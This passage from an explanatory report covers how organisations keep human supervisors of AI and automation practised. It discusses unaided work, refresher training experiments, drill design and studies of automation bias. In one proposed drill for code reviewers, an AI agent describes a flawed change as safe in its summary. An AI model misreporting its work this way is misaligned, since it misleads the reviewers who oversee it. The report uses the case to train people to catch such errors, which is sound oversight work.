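Unaided work causes few extra misses per reader, but they add up across an organisation. Suppose a reader handles 2,000 cases a year, a tenth of them unaided, and 0.5% of cases are positive, meaning that they contain the disease or error the reader is looking for. The 200 unaided cases will then include one positive on average. If readers find 80% of positives alone and 98% with the machine, as in the earlier example of a reviewer and a machine with independent evidence, each reader will miss an extra 0.18 positives a year, or one every five or six years. An organisation with 50 such readers will have nine extra misses a year.

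Having the machine check each case after the reader can prevent most of the misses. The reader completes the case unaided, and the machine then raises an alert if its answer differs. Among the 50 readers' 10,000 unaided cases, there would be 50 positives, of which the readers would miss ten. A machine that finds 89% of positives, and whose misses are unrelated to the readers', would flag about nine of those ten. The reader still gets practice and immediate feedback, although the machine's answer is sometimes wrong.

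This works only if someone acts on the alerts. If the readers changed their minds as rarely as the veterinary radiologists did, nearly all ten positives would still be missed. The readers would also have some reason to ignore the alerts, since a machine that wrongly flags 10% of sound cases would raise about 900 false alerts on cases they had correctly passed. Only one alert in a hundred would point to a real miss. An organisation can deal with this by sending disagreements to a second reader, which here would mean about 9% more reading, or by having the machine raise only high-confidence alerts. The second approach produces fewer false alerts but catches fewer misses. A German screening programme with more than 460,000 women used a version of it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the AI provided a "safety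 net" for examinations it classified as suspicious with high confidence, and gave no prediction where its confidence was low.

A machine can also reduce the harm while the person is still working. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) tested driving assistance that steers learners towards situations they can learn from. In simulator studies with 60 learners, it produced up to seven times the improvement in unassisted driving that ordinary assistance did, with half as many collisions as practising alone. The learners were acquiring a manual skill, so the results are weak evidence about how to maintain an expert's ability to read scans. Other kinds of work could still use the idea of giving less help when a mistake would be harmless and more when it would not. An accountant can practise on invoices that nobody will pay until next week, and a code reviewer on changes that are easy to reverse.

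Supervisors should practise on old cases or in a simulator when a machine cannot check their work afterwards and a mistake would be serious and permanent. The same applies to any supervisor whose last test fell below the standard for working alone.

### Why routine practice misses rare findings

The low rate of positives that keeps the harm small also limits what people can learn. The reader in the example sees an average of one positive a year among the 200 unaided cases, and the chance of seeing none in a given year is about 37% (0.995^200). If the most dangerous kind of finding makes up a tenth of all positives, the reader will see it unaided about once in ten years.

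Doing more unaided work hardly solves this. If the reader did half of all cases unaided, they would see five positives a year that way, and the harm would be five times as great. Even if they never used the machine, they would see only ten. Accountants looking for fraud and programmers looking for security flaws have the same problem.

The other 199 cases still maintain the reader's search routine and sense of what a normal case looks like, which helps to prevent false alarms. But a reader who has correctly passed hundreds of normal scans can feel well practised without having recognised a tumour unaided for two years.

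A training manager can therefore estimate how much practice unaided work provides in each skill on the list by multiplying the number of unaided cases a year by the share that call for that skill. If a finding appears in 20% of cases, 200 unaided cases provide 40 examples a year, which may be enough practice. If they provide only one or two, the organisation has to collect examples from past cases and give them to people as practice.

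## Designing refresher training

People see too few rare findings in everyday work to stay practised at them, so an organisation has to schedule some of the practice. It must decide what people do in each session, which cases to use and how far apart to space the sessions. Most experiments on refresher training concern procedures, such as starting up a plant. Their results help in choosing a method but are weaker evidence about how often someone needs to practise reading scans or finding faults.

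### Four methods

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, work from a theory that people seldom lose a learned skill outright. They lose access to it as newer memories compete with it, and a refresher restores that access. Different methods might do this in different ways:

- In full practice, people repeat the whole task, usually with instructions to hand. Repetition turns remembered instructions into a routine that takes less thought.
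- In a skill test, people do the task once without help. The effort of recalling it should strengthen the memory, and the conditions resemble those of a real takeover.
- In mental rehearsal, people go through the task in their heads or on paper. This exercises their memory of the steps without tying up any equipment.
- People can also watch someone else do the task, which shows them what good and bad performance look like but doesn't make them recall anything.

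There is limited evidence that watching a skill being performed works as refresher training. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which people watched a video of effective and ineffective performance during a break from practice. The video did not reduce skill decay, but it helped people apply the skill in a new situation.

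Two earlier studies by Frank and Kluge, each with 68 people, tested the other methods on a simulated process control task. In the first, full practice and a skill test both helped people retain the skill, though the test was more mentally demanding. In the second, mental rehearsal and a written test of the procedure helped people retain their knowledge. Their ability to carry out the procedure still declined moderately, so a quiz on the emergency manual is a poor substitute for doing the task.

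### Comparing the methods on three procedures

Frank and Kluge recruited 240 engineering students for three studies of 80 each. The students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant, which separates gas from dirty water. The start-up took three or four minutes, and they also had to check the level of one tank every 50 seconds.

The procedure differed between the studies. The fixed sequence had 13 steps. The contingent sequence added a choice between two sets of further steps, depending on a temperature. In the parallel sequence, students carried out the 13 steps while watching a second tank and adjusting the plant when the tank's level rose or fell too far.

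Students trained for two hours in the first week. In the second week, a quarter of them started the plant four times with the manual available. Another quarter started it once without the manual, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. A third group rehearsed on a computer by putting steps in order, finding errors in a sequence and labelling valves. The rest had no refresher. In the third week everyone started the plant without help, and Frank and Kluge scored the first attempt. They left out 14 students who had not produced enough gas during training.

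The table shows mistakes as a share of the maximum possible, followed by the average amount of gas produced.

| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Contingent sequence | Parallel sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full practice | 26%, 207 litres | 35%, 106 litres | 35%, 294 litres |
| Skill test | 39%, 135 litres | 60%, 160 litres | 48%, 159 litres |
| Mental rehearsal | 42%, 113 litres | 60%, 1 litre | 43%, 157 litres |
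| None | 53%, 83 litres | 67%, 19 litres | 64%, 44 litres |

Across the three studies, students who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and full practice worked better than a skill test. The skill test and mental rehearsal did not differ significantly in mistakes, but on the contingent sequence, students who had only rehearsed mentally produced almost no gas.

Frank and Kluge suggest using tests for tasks with many steps to remember, and practice for tasks that divide a person's attention. The parallel sequence supports the second suggestion, since students who had practised produced nearly twice as much gas as those who had taken a test. The evidence for the first suggestion is mixed. On the contingent sequence, the difference in gas production between the two groups was not statistically significant, and students who had practised made far fewer mistakes.

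The comparison also favours practice, because the students who practised did four start-ups and the tested students did one. Frank and Kluge conclude that a test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but they also report that each refresher took about 30 minutes. A sensible compromise is to start a session with an unaided attempt and spend the rest practising whatever went wrong.

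None of the methods preserved the skill completely. A week after full practice, students produced between a third and almost three-quarters less gas than in their best attempt during training. Comparing a best attempt with a first attempt exaggerates the loss, and the students were beginners, but a single refresher soon after training is still not enough.

### Refreshers and stress

A takeover is usually more stressful than a training session. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, tested whether a refresher protects people from the effects of stress. They taught engineering students the fixed sequence and analysed the results of 76 of them. A week later, about half did four practice start-ups as a refresher.

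In the third week, about half of each group gave a mock job interview and counted backwards in 17s in front of a camera and two unresponsive assessors. The others did similar tasks without an audience. Everyone then started up the plant.

| Group | Gas produced | Tank checks, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refresher, no stress | 257 litres | 3.00 |
| Refresher, stress | 276 litres | 2.42 |
| No refresher, no stress | 127 litres | 2.05 |
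| No refresher, stress | 150 litres | 1.55 |

The refresher roughly doubled production. Stress had no significant effect on production, but it made people miss more tank checks, by about the same amount whether or not they had practised. The refresher helped by raising overall performance, so performance could fall further before it became poor. Training should include secondary checks like these, since stress seems to affect them first. However, the interview ended before the start-up began, and fear of embarrassment may affect people differently from a dangerous fault.

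People without a refresher caught up by the third attempt, when production no longer differed significantly between the groups. Catching up through practice would not help in a sudden emergency, but an operator who knows a restart is coming could practice it two or three times on a simulator that morning.

### How much of the evidence concerns interpretation

All these experiments tested procedures. The contingent sequence comes closest to interpretation, because students had to read a temperature and choose what to do next. But they knew both options in advance, whereas someone diagnosing a fault may not know the options.

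*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* set out to cover complex cognitive skills. It drew on 58 documents from 1972 to 2019, of which 28% focused on process industries and 24% on the military. But the tasks that the studies called complex ranged from following a procedure to mainly cognitive work, so the paper contains much less evidence on interpretation than the number of documents suggests.

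People who had learned how the parts of a system affect one another still performed accurately after a period without practice, and could apply what they knew to new situations. This finding seems relevant to diagnosis, and one of the studies behind it, by Linou and Kontogiannis, concerned fault-finding in manufacturing. Well-drilled routines did not always transfer to new situations. A refresher for plant operators should therefore ask them to explain both why a fault produces a particular pattern of readings and what to do about it. The review advises teaching beginners the basic routine first, because explanations of the whole system can overload them.

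### Two trials in the chemical industry

*Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!* (Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge, 2025) reports tests of refreshers in chemical companies. At Merck, 27 second-year apprentices learned to make n-butyllithium in a virtual-reality copy of a plant. About three weeks later, roughly half of them repeated the stage with two emergencies. Two to three weeks after that, 24 apprentices took the final test.

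In one emergency, the apprentices had two minutes to stop an overheating container from exploding. The 11 who had repeated the stage solved it in 16 seconds on average, and the 13 others took 38. They also finished the whole stage in about 10 minutes, compared with 16. The groups did not differ significantly in mistakes or knowledge of the process. In the next stage, which neither group had repeated, the refresher brought no significant advantage. The apprentices had become faster at an emergency they had already seen, which doesn't show that they would be better at diagnosing a new one.

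At Covestro, 45 people took part in three half-hour games during their shifts, as a refresher for a course on teamwork and safety. In one game, players secretly dropped a black or white stone into a bag to show whether they had ever made a particular mistake. In another, they chose how a story based on a real incident should continue.

The researchers had to drop their planned comparison group because of shift work, and missing answers left fewer than 30 people in each main analysis. The average score on four safety scenarios was 2.36 out of 4 before the games and 2.35 afterwards, and people did not report using the course's techniques significantly more often. Vogel and colleagues interpret the lack of change as a sign that people had kept their skills. They acknowledge that, because they had no comparison group, they cannot tell whether those skills would have faded without the games.

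*What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025), a journal article on the same trials, is more positive. Its abstract reports fewer errors at Merck and increases in teamwork behaviour and awareness at Covestro. In the detailed German report, none of these changes is statistically significant.

Covestro's training sessions were supposed to be a week apart, but one group waited 75 days between the first and the second. An organisation that wants regular refreshers needs to put them on the shift roster.

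### Setting the interval

None of these experiments shows how often an experienced supervisor needs a refresher, because they lasted only a few weeks and involved students, apprentices or a team course. The studies in the 2022 review had an average gap of 17 weeks without practice. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, notes that standard academic studies lack data on long gaps and more complex skills.

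The review reports that people who had spread their training over several sessions lost little skill over a long gap. If people forget mainly because they lose access to what they learned, a refresher session helps most when recall has become difficult but is still possible. Recall takes little effort if the session comes too early, and people need retraining if it comes too late. A practical approach is to start with short gaps between sessions and lengthen them for as long as people still do well on their first attempt.

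An organisation can use its own test results to estimate how long a gap is safe. Suppose that a group's average sensitivity (d′) is 2.5 after training and 2.2 three months later, that people need at least 2.0, and that they lose the same share of their remaining skill each month. Then:

months until the standard is reached = 3 × ln(2.5 ÷ 2.0) ÷ ln(2.5 ÷ 2.2) ≈ 5.2

A refresher every four months would leave some margin, but the right interval depends heavily on the accuracy of the second score. With one reviewer and a test of 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, that score could easily be wrong by 0.2. If the true score were 2.0, the reviewer would already be at the limit after three months, and if it were 2.4, the limit would be 16 months away. Averaging the scores of 25 reviewers narrows the range to about four and a half to six months. The organisation can then set one interval for the group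 and shorten it for anyone who does badly on a test.

More elaborate models are designed to predict when each person will need training. NLR's model predicts performance from a person's experience, the quality of their training, the task, personal factors and working conditions. ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone (2022), in *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, tried it on five military air traffic controllers. They tested the controllers in a simulator, gave extra training to those below standard, and tested them again after two to four months with little or no practice. The task included guiding an aircraft down by radar after the normal landing system failed, which controllers rarely have to do.

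The two sessions did not differ significantly, but five people are too few to establish the model's accuracy. The model assumes that experienced people generally retain skills longer. Yet the one expert in the group, an instructor who had not handled complex traffic for 18 months, needed full extra training, while a less experienced instructor with the same gap did not. This could be chance, but it is another reason not to rely on seniority.

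Some machine-learning models can update their predictions as each person's results come in, but this does not necessarily make them more accurate. In one comparison, a conventional learning-and-forgetting equation had an average error of 8%, while the machine-learning models' errors ranged from 10% to 27.5%. Even an 8% error matters for someone just above the standard. For now, trainers can use a model to help decide when to test someone, but they shouldn't use it as a reason to skip the test.

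### Building case sets rich in rare findings

Practice for interpretive work needs good cases as well as a good schedule, and the training manager has to choose them deliberately:

1. List the dangerous findings that people rarely meet without the machine's help.
2. Collect several examples of each, some obvious and some subtle, with answers that later events confirmed. Good sources include incident reports, near misses, other organisations' archives and cases that the machine got wrong.
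3. Add harmless cases that look similar. Without them, people can score well by flagging anything unusual.
4. Add ordinary cases, so that people also practise deciding that nothing is wrong.
5. Set some cases aside for tests, and never use them for practice.

The harmless look-alikes take the most thought. A code reviewer might compare a dangerous change that lets users open a file without checking their permission with one that seems to leave out the check but performs it elsewhere in the program. An accountant might compare an invoice split to avoid an approval limit with a genuine payment in instalments.

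People who practise on sets full of dangerous cases may start to expect danger too often. The organisation should tell them that the set is not typical and watch for a rise in false alarms in their ordinary work. If false alarms rise, a few sessions with a more realistic mix of cases could help.

### Feedback and simulators

In Volz's experiment, people who practised without feedback never recovered their early losses. The 2022 review reports that feedback seems to improve accuracy and motivation. During practice, people should learn the right answer after each case, while the case is still fresh. During a test, they should get feedback only at the end, so that it doesn't affect later answers.

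Useful feedback also identifies what kind of mistake someone made. A radiologist may miss a tumour by never looking at that part of the lung, seeing the spot but dismissing it, or mistaking it for an old scar. The first mistake calls for a more systematic search, and the other two call for comparing tumours with things that resemble them. Trainers can tell these mistakes apart by asking people to mark where they looked and give a reason for each answer. People also need to know when they correctly passed a sound case, because otherwise they will hear only reasons to be more suspicious.

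Expensive equipment is often unnecessary. According to *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries*, how well people retain complex cognitive skills depends less on an exercise's physical realism than on whether it makes them think as they would at work. Highly realistic simulators are more useful for learning how a system changes over time and for getting used to pressure. The Merck trial did not compare virtual reality with anything cheaper, so it does not show that the headsets were necessary.

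Refresher practice needs a simulator when the person's actions change the evidence. A plant operator's actions alter the next readings, so the simulator has to respond to them, though it can run on an ordinary computer, as in Frank and Kluge's studies. A scan, a set of accounts or a piece of code stays the same while someone studies it, so the normal workstation with the AI switched off is enough.

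### A one-year schedule for searching unmarked scans

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example has 25 radiologists who all learned to search chest scans before the AI arrived. The hospital wants them to remain able to search unmarked scans. Searching a scan without writing a report takes about five minutes.

| Week | Session | Scans | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Test | 24 | To get a starting score and see what each person misses |
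| 2 | Practice | 12 | To correct those mistakes soon after the test |
| 6 | Practice | 12 | To make people recall the search routine after a longer gap |
| 14 | Practice, after watching recordings of one good and one poor search | 12 | To help people apply the routine to unfamiliar scans |
| 30 | Practice, while also watching a queue for urgent scans | 12 | To practise dividing attention, as they would during an outage |
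| 46 | Test with new scans | 24 | To measure the change, with six weeks left in the year for extra practice |

Most sessions use full practice because it led to the fewest mistakes in Frank and Kluge's studies. The radiologist starts each practice session by writing down the search order from memory, which takes a minute and adds a little mental rehearsal. The first four scans serve as a small test without feedback, and the radiologist then gets feedback after each of the other eight. The sessions run on the hospital's normal viewing software with the AI's marks hidden.

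The gaps between sessions start at two weeks, double until they reach 16, and then stay at 16. Sixteen weeks is close to the 17-week average in the review, and less research supports longer gaps. If the group's results on the first four scans are clearly worse in week 30 than in week 14, the hospital should return to eight-week gaps.

Five of the 12 scans in each practice session contain a dangerous finding, and two of those five contain a second one, to catch radiologists who stop looking after the first. Three of the other seven contain a harmless look-alike. Over the four practice sessions, ten dangerous conditions each appear twice as the main finding, in different sessions. Including the tests, each radiologist sees 40 scans with a dangerous finding over the year, compared with about one in ordinary unaided work.

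Each test includes ten scans with dangerous findings, and anyone who spots five or fewer gets extra practice. A radiologist who normally finds 80% has a 3% chance of scoring that low, while one who normally finds 40% has an 83% chance. Someone who has slipped to 65% would usually pass, so the hospital also needs to look at the combined results of all 25 radiologists to detect a smaller decline.

The 96 scans take each radiologist eight hours a year, and feedback adds about two more. If that is too much, the hospital should shorten the sessions before removing any, because removing one would leave a longer gap between the others. A session of six scans with three dangerous findings would still give radiologists something to recall.

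## Practising the takeover itself

In a real takeover, supervisors have to notice for themselves that the machine has gone wrong, often while busy with something else. Scheduled practice leaves this out, because a radiologist in a practice session already knows that the AI's marks are hidden and that some of the scans contain disease. Even a supervisor whose skills are intact can fail by deferring to the machine or losing track of the situation.

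Suppose that a program in a chemical plant diagnoses faults for the operator. A reactor is overheating because a cooling valve has stuck, but the program blames a faulty temperature sensor. The operator then has to do six things:

1. **Notice that the machine is wrong.** The diagnosis looks like any other, so the operator has to compare it with the readings. A second sensor also shows the temperature rising, which one faulty sensor can't explain.
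2. **Stop relying on it.** The operator has to set aside the recommended repair, and anything else that follows from the wrong diagnosis.
3. **Rebuild a picture of the situation.** The operator needs to know how hot the reactor is, how fast it is heating and what the automation has already adjusted.
4. **Form and test a diagnosis.** Low cooling flow could mean a stuck valve or a failing pump. If the pressure at the pump is normal, the valve is the likelier cause.
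5. **Act.** Opening a bypass around the valve restores cooling. If the temperature is climbing fast, the operator should stop feeding in chemicals before finishing the diagnosis, because that limits the heat whatever the cause.
6. **Watch for a second fault.** A tank elsewhere may be filling up in the meantime.

An ordinary fault-diagnosis test covers only the fourth of these. People taking it are given a fault and have to find the cause, so they can pass without having to notice that something is wrong.

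### Expected and unexpected emergencies

In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams published an experiment on working Boeing 747 pilots, described in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). All 18 pilots responded correctly when emergencies in a simulator matched the ones in training, but when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, pilots took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors. They knew what to do, but had trouble recognising which emergency they were in. Geven attributed this to routine drills leaving out practice at recognising an emergency in its different forms.

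Surprise can also disrupt familiar skills. EASA, the European aviation regulator, warns that surprised pilots may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* gives the example of Colgan Air flight 3407, which crashed in New York State in 2009. When the aircraft unexpectedly stalled, the crew pulled back on the controls and overrode an automatic safety system.

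*Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used rare or puzzling simulator events to surprise pilots, and sudden, loud or threatening ones to startle them. An AI makes no noise when it misreads a scan or writes unsafe code, so drills for the people who check its work should aim to surprise them rather than startle them. A siren would make such a drill more stressful without testing whether anyone can recognise the error.

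No organisation can rehearse every surprise. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, point out that advanced aircraft can get into too many different states for checklists to cover them all. Training therefore has to teach something that still helps in situations trainees have not practised.

Dutch researchers tested one way to do this in an experiment published in 2018. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each made 14 practice runs with an engine or rudder failure, learning to control the aircraft when one engine pulled harder than the other. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and repeated nearly identical runs. For the other ten, the type of failure changed every two runs, and its timing and the wind also varied.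 Before each new type of failure, they knew only that something would go wrong.

All the pilots then flew a scenario that neither group had practised. The right engine lost power during take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had to work out how to land safely.

| | Varied, unpredictable practice | Repeated, predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
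| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on slowing to 80 knots, where too much power could roll the aircraft | 19% | 56% |
| Ease of understanding the failures, rated out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.10 |

Three pilots from the predictable group added power when they lost control, which made things worse. Yet this group had generally been quicker to name the fault during practice. An instructor who judged the pilots by that speed would have wrongly concluded that this group was better prepared.

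Varied practice did not make pilots better at handling surprises in general. The groups did not differ significantly in another test, where the fault was unrelated to the practice runs: the airspeed indicator gradually drifted too low. Drills should therefore vary the details of failures that share a principle. Practising different cooling failures would probably help an operator with a new cooling failure, but not with a corrupted database.

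The pilots practised for only about half an hour and took the tests in the same session, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. It also changed variety and predictability together, so their separate effects are unknown. Even so, the result suggests that too little variety in practice may be why the Boeing 747 pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than those who hadn't.

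### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Organisations often warn people that a machine can be wrong. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared such warnings with direct experience of a machine failing. Their participants supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, helped by a program that detected and diagnosed faults.

In an early experiment with 24 people, half saw the program make wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest only heard that it could fail. Those who had seen the failures later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but the study did not establish that they followed wrong advice less often. People who followed wrong advice tended to have checked less, so more checking should help, though the researchers concluded that training might not remove the risk completely.

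In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) then trained people with missed alarms instead. They analysed the results of 23 engineering students. During training, the program failed to report two of ten faults to about half of the students, while the others only received a warning. In the 100-minute session that followed, it missed two more faults and finally made a wrong diagnosis.

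| | Saw missed alarms in training | Only received a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was showing | 19 | 14 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

Seeing missed alarms did not protect students from following the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings when checking earlier diagnoses, compared with only 49% for those who followed it.

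The groups were small, but the results suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. A trainer should therefore list all the machine's functions and show trainees a failure of each. For the hospital's scan-reading AI, these might include an unmarked tumour, a wrong measurement, an urgent scan at the bottom of the queue and a draft report that names the wrong lung.

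The warned group learned almost as much from one failure at work as the others had learned from the training. The advantage of training is that the first failure can't hurt anyone.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested whether a past failure stops people from following wrong advice. Half of their 88 students received a wrong diagnosis from the program at the start of their work with it. When the program gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the other 44. The earlier failure happened during the work, not in training, but a drill could provide the same experience.

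The protection from an early failure may not last. When the final wrong diagnosis followed five correct ones, counted from the early failure or, for students who had not met one, from the start of the session, none of the 22 students who had met the early failure accepted it, compared with 6 of the 22 who had not. When it followed 20 correct ones, 2 students who had met the early failure and 3 who had not accepted it. These numbers are too small to prove that the benefit faded, and students who had met the early failure kept checking nearly everything. Still, an organisation should not rely on a single drill to protect people for years.

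Checking the readings did not always keep students from following the wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 who followed it, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, and one knew that the readings contradicted the program but followed it anyway. A log of someone's checks can therefore be complete even if they took in very little.

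Wrong advice from medical AI affects professionals too. In the mammography experiment described earlier, the 27 radiologists misread most images when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right. Correct suggestions may have raised that 80% figure, so the difference may overstate how much wrong advice reduces accuracy compared with working unaided.

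A warning may not prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Two other studies support the mammography experiment's finding that experience helps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found much less automation bias among more senior trainees, although it tested only 20 residents on written cases.

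These experiments measured how people respond to bad advice but did not train anyone to resist it. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends teaching young pathologists about AI's limits early, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recommends targeted training and simulation, but neither tests its recommendation. The Berlin experiments are more informative about training, although they involved students and a simpler program, which gave a short diagnosis that people could check against a few readings. A language model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, and *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests this may make people more likely to accept the answer. Drills for supervisors of such systems should therefore include wrong answers with convincing explanations.

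### Fixation on the first fault

A supervisor who handles the first fault well may miss the next one. Cognitive lock-up is the tendency to stay focused on an initial failure and neglect later ones. Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center studied it in 85 students who monitored a simulated cockpit display. The autopilot failed first, then an engine.

According to *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), students with better working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, corrected the first failure sooner and switched to the next one more quickly. The influence of working memory and sustained attention grew from one failure to the next.

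Jipp suggests selecting operators for these abilities or training operators in them, but the study tested neither. It found a correlation among students, which doesn't show that a memory test would identify the best control-room operators and is far too little evidence for rejecting applicants. An experienced operator might make up for an average memory by recognising a familiar fault at once. The correlation also doesn't show that memory exercises would improve anyone's response to a real failure.

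Jipp suggests that the automation should rank failures by priority, which would not depend on finding exceptional operators. Trainers can also include a second fault in drills and teach people to check the whole system after each major action. Where two people are on duty, one can deal with the fault while the other watches everything else. These precautions are reasonable, but Jipp did not test them.

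### Training in stages

Kluge (2016), in *Cognitive Readiness*, proposes a training programme for control-room operators that builds up to such situations. It distinguishes three kinds:

- Routine situations are everyday monitoring and control.
- Non-routine but normal situations, such as starting up a plant after a long time, have a known procedure that people seldom use.
- Abnormal situations are ambiguous and threatening, leave little time and require people to solve a problem without a ready-made procedure.

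Most of the refresher experiments on plant start-up concern situations that are non-routine but normal, whereas a takeover after a wrong diagnosis is usually closer to an abnormal situation.

The first stage of Kluge's programme trains individual operators. Trainers choose events by their difficulty, importance and frequency, turn them into simulator scenarios and arrange them from routine to abnormal. Each session opens with a briefing, such as a shift handover. In the debriefing, the trainer explains what the plant was doing, which cues mattered and how the event resembled earlier ones. After operators have seen the whole task, they separately practise any parts that need to become automatic. The gaps between sessions gradually lengthen.

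In the second stage, teams who work together face problems they have to solve jointly. They practise questioning one another's explanations, working under stress and changing how they coordinate as the pressure rises. They also review their teamwork.

Kluge does not report a trial of the whole programme, so the evidence for it comes from research on its parts. Its gradual increase in difficulty does not necessarily conflict with the Dutch experiment, where unpredictable practice worked better from the start, because those pilots already knew how to fly. Beginners probably need to learn what a normal process looks like before they can learn much from surprises, whereas experienced supervisors can start with varied failures.

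The individual stage would need little change to suit radiologists, accountants and code reviewers. The team stage matters less to someone who works alone, although radiologists in a hospital would still have to agree on who reads which scans during an AI outage.

### A drill from start to finish

The stuck cooling valve can serve as a 40-minute simulator drill for one operator. The times and limits below are examples, and a real plant would set its own by how quickly its process becomes dangerous.

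The operator already knows that the diagnostic program can be wrong, but not whether it will be wrong in this session. In the briefing, presented as a shift handover, the operator learns that the reactor is halfway through a batch, everything is normal and a colleague will be away from the control room for an hour. The relevant readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, as in the Berlin experiments, so the simulator can record each check.

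| Time | What happens | What the trainee sees | What the instructor records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 minutes | Three minor faults occur | Correct alarms and diagnoses | Readings opened before accepting each diagnosis |
| 22 minutes | The cooling valve sticks, partly closed | The reactor temperature starts to rise | Whether the trainee notices before the alarm |
| 24 minutes | The program makes a wrong diagnosis | An alarm, and advice to replace the temperature sensor | Readings opened, and the time taken to accept or reject the advice |
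| Just after that decision | The simulation pauses for a minute | Questions about what the program said, what the trainee checked and what the readings showed | The answers, for comparison with the log |
| After the pause | The reactor keeps heating until the trainee intervenes | Readings that respond to the trainee's actions | The trainee's diagnosis, actions and predictions of what each action will do |
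| Two minutes after the trainee's first action on the reactor | A storage tank starts to overfill, and its alarm fails | A rising level on another screen | Time until the trainee notices |

The simulation also pauses after one of the correct diagnoses, so trainees don't learn to treat a pause as a sign of trouble. If the trainee accepts the wrong advice and the reactor reaches its temperature limit, the instructor ends the drill.

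To pass, the trainee must:

- accept the three correct diagnoses
- reject the wrong one within three minutes of the alarm
- stop the feed before the reactor reaches its temperature limit
- identify the stuck valve and give evidence that rules out the pump
- notice the rising tank within four minutes.

The first requirement prevents someone from passing by rejecting everything. The evidence about the pump makes a lucky guess less likely. One pass is still weak evidence of readiness. A person who can handle 70% of such drills has a 70% chance of passing one, but only a 34% chance of passing three different ones in a row.

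In the debriefing, the trainee first describes what happened from memory. The instructor then replays the recording, and together they find where the takeover went wrong.

| What the record shows | Likely problem | What to practise next |
|---|---|---|
| The trainee accepted the wrong advice without opening the second temperature reading or the cooling flow | Too little checking | Drills with other wrong diagnoses |
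| The trainee opened both but could not report what they showed | Looking without taking in the information | Saying what each reading means before accepting a diagnosis |
| The trainee reported the contradiction but accepted the advice | Discounting the evidence | Discussing what evidence is enough to overrule the program |
| The trainee rejected the advice but blamed the pump | Weak diagnostic skill | Refresher training on telling the two faults apart |
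| The trainee fixed the cooling but missed the tank | Cognitive lock-up | Looking over the whole plant after each action |

The instructor finishes with a different event that illustrates the same principle, such as a clogged filter that the program had misdiagnosed as a broken flow meter. In both cases, several independent readings agreed with one another and contradicted the program. The trainee can use that pattern in events that involve neither a valve nor a filter.

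A version for code reviewers could use a change that passes all its tests because none of them checks who is allowed to open a file. The AI agent would describe the change as safe in its summary. The reviewer would have an hour instead of three minutes, and another file would contain a second flaw. The instructor would record which files and tests the reviewer opened, then ask the reviewer what each one showed. The Berlin results about checking probably carry over to this task, but the flight experiments are less relevant because pilots had to keep control while they thought.

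### When a drill becomes predictable

Suppose 40 of a plant's 100 operators check carefully enough to pass the cooling drill. The plant runs the drill every month and always puts the wrong diagnosis fourth, and half of the other 60 operators learn this from colleagues. If those 30 now pass by rejecting the fourth diagnosis and preparing the rest of their answers in advance, the pass rate rises from 40% to 70%, although nobody has become better at noticing that the program is wrong.

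The plant can test for this by making the second diagnosis wrong and the fourth one correct. Operators who rely on what they have heard will then get both wrong. If the pass rate drops back to about 40%, most of the apparent improvement came from knowing the drill in advance.

A drill can also become predictable within a single session. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the warned group overlooked the first fault the automation missed far more often than the trained group did, but the difference had almost vanished by the second fault. Once people have seen one failure, they look for more, so only the first failure in a session shows whether someone checks without a prompt. In the cooling drill, a trainee who misses the overfilling tank has a clear weakness, but one who notices it may only have become more alert after the wrong diagnosis.

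An organisation therefore needs several versions of each drill that vary the cause, the timing and the function that fails, but teach the same principle. Some sessions should contain no machine error, and others should contain a correct diagnosis that looks suspicious at first. Otherwise people might start overruling a machine that is usually right. Formal tests should use a version that nobody on the staff has seen.

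## Retraining people who lost the skill or never learned it

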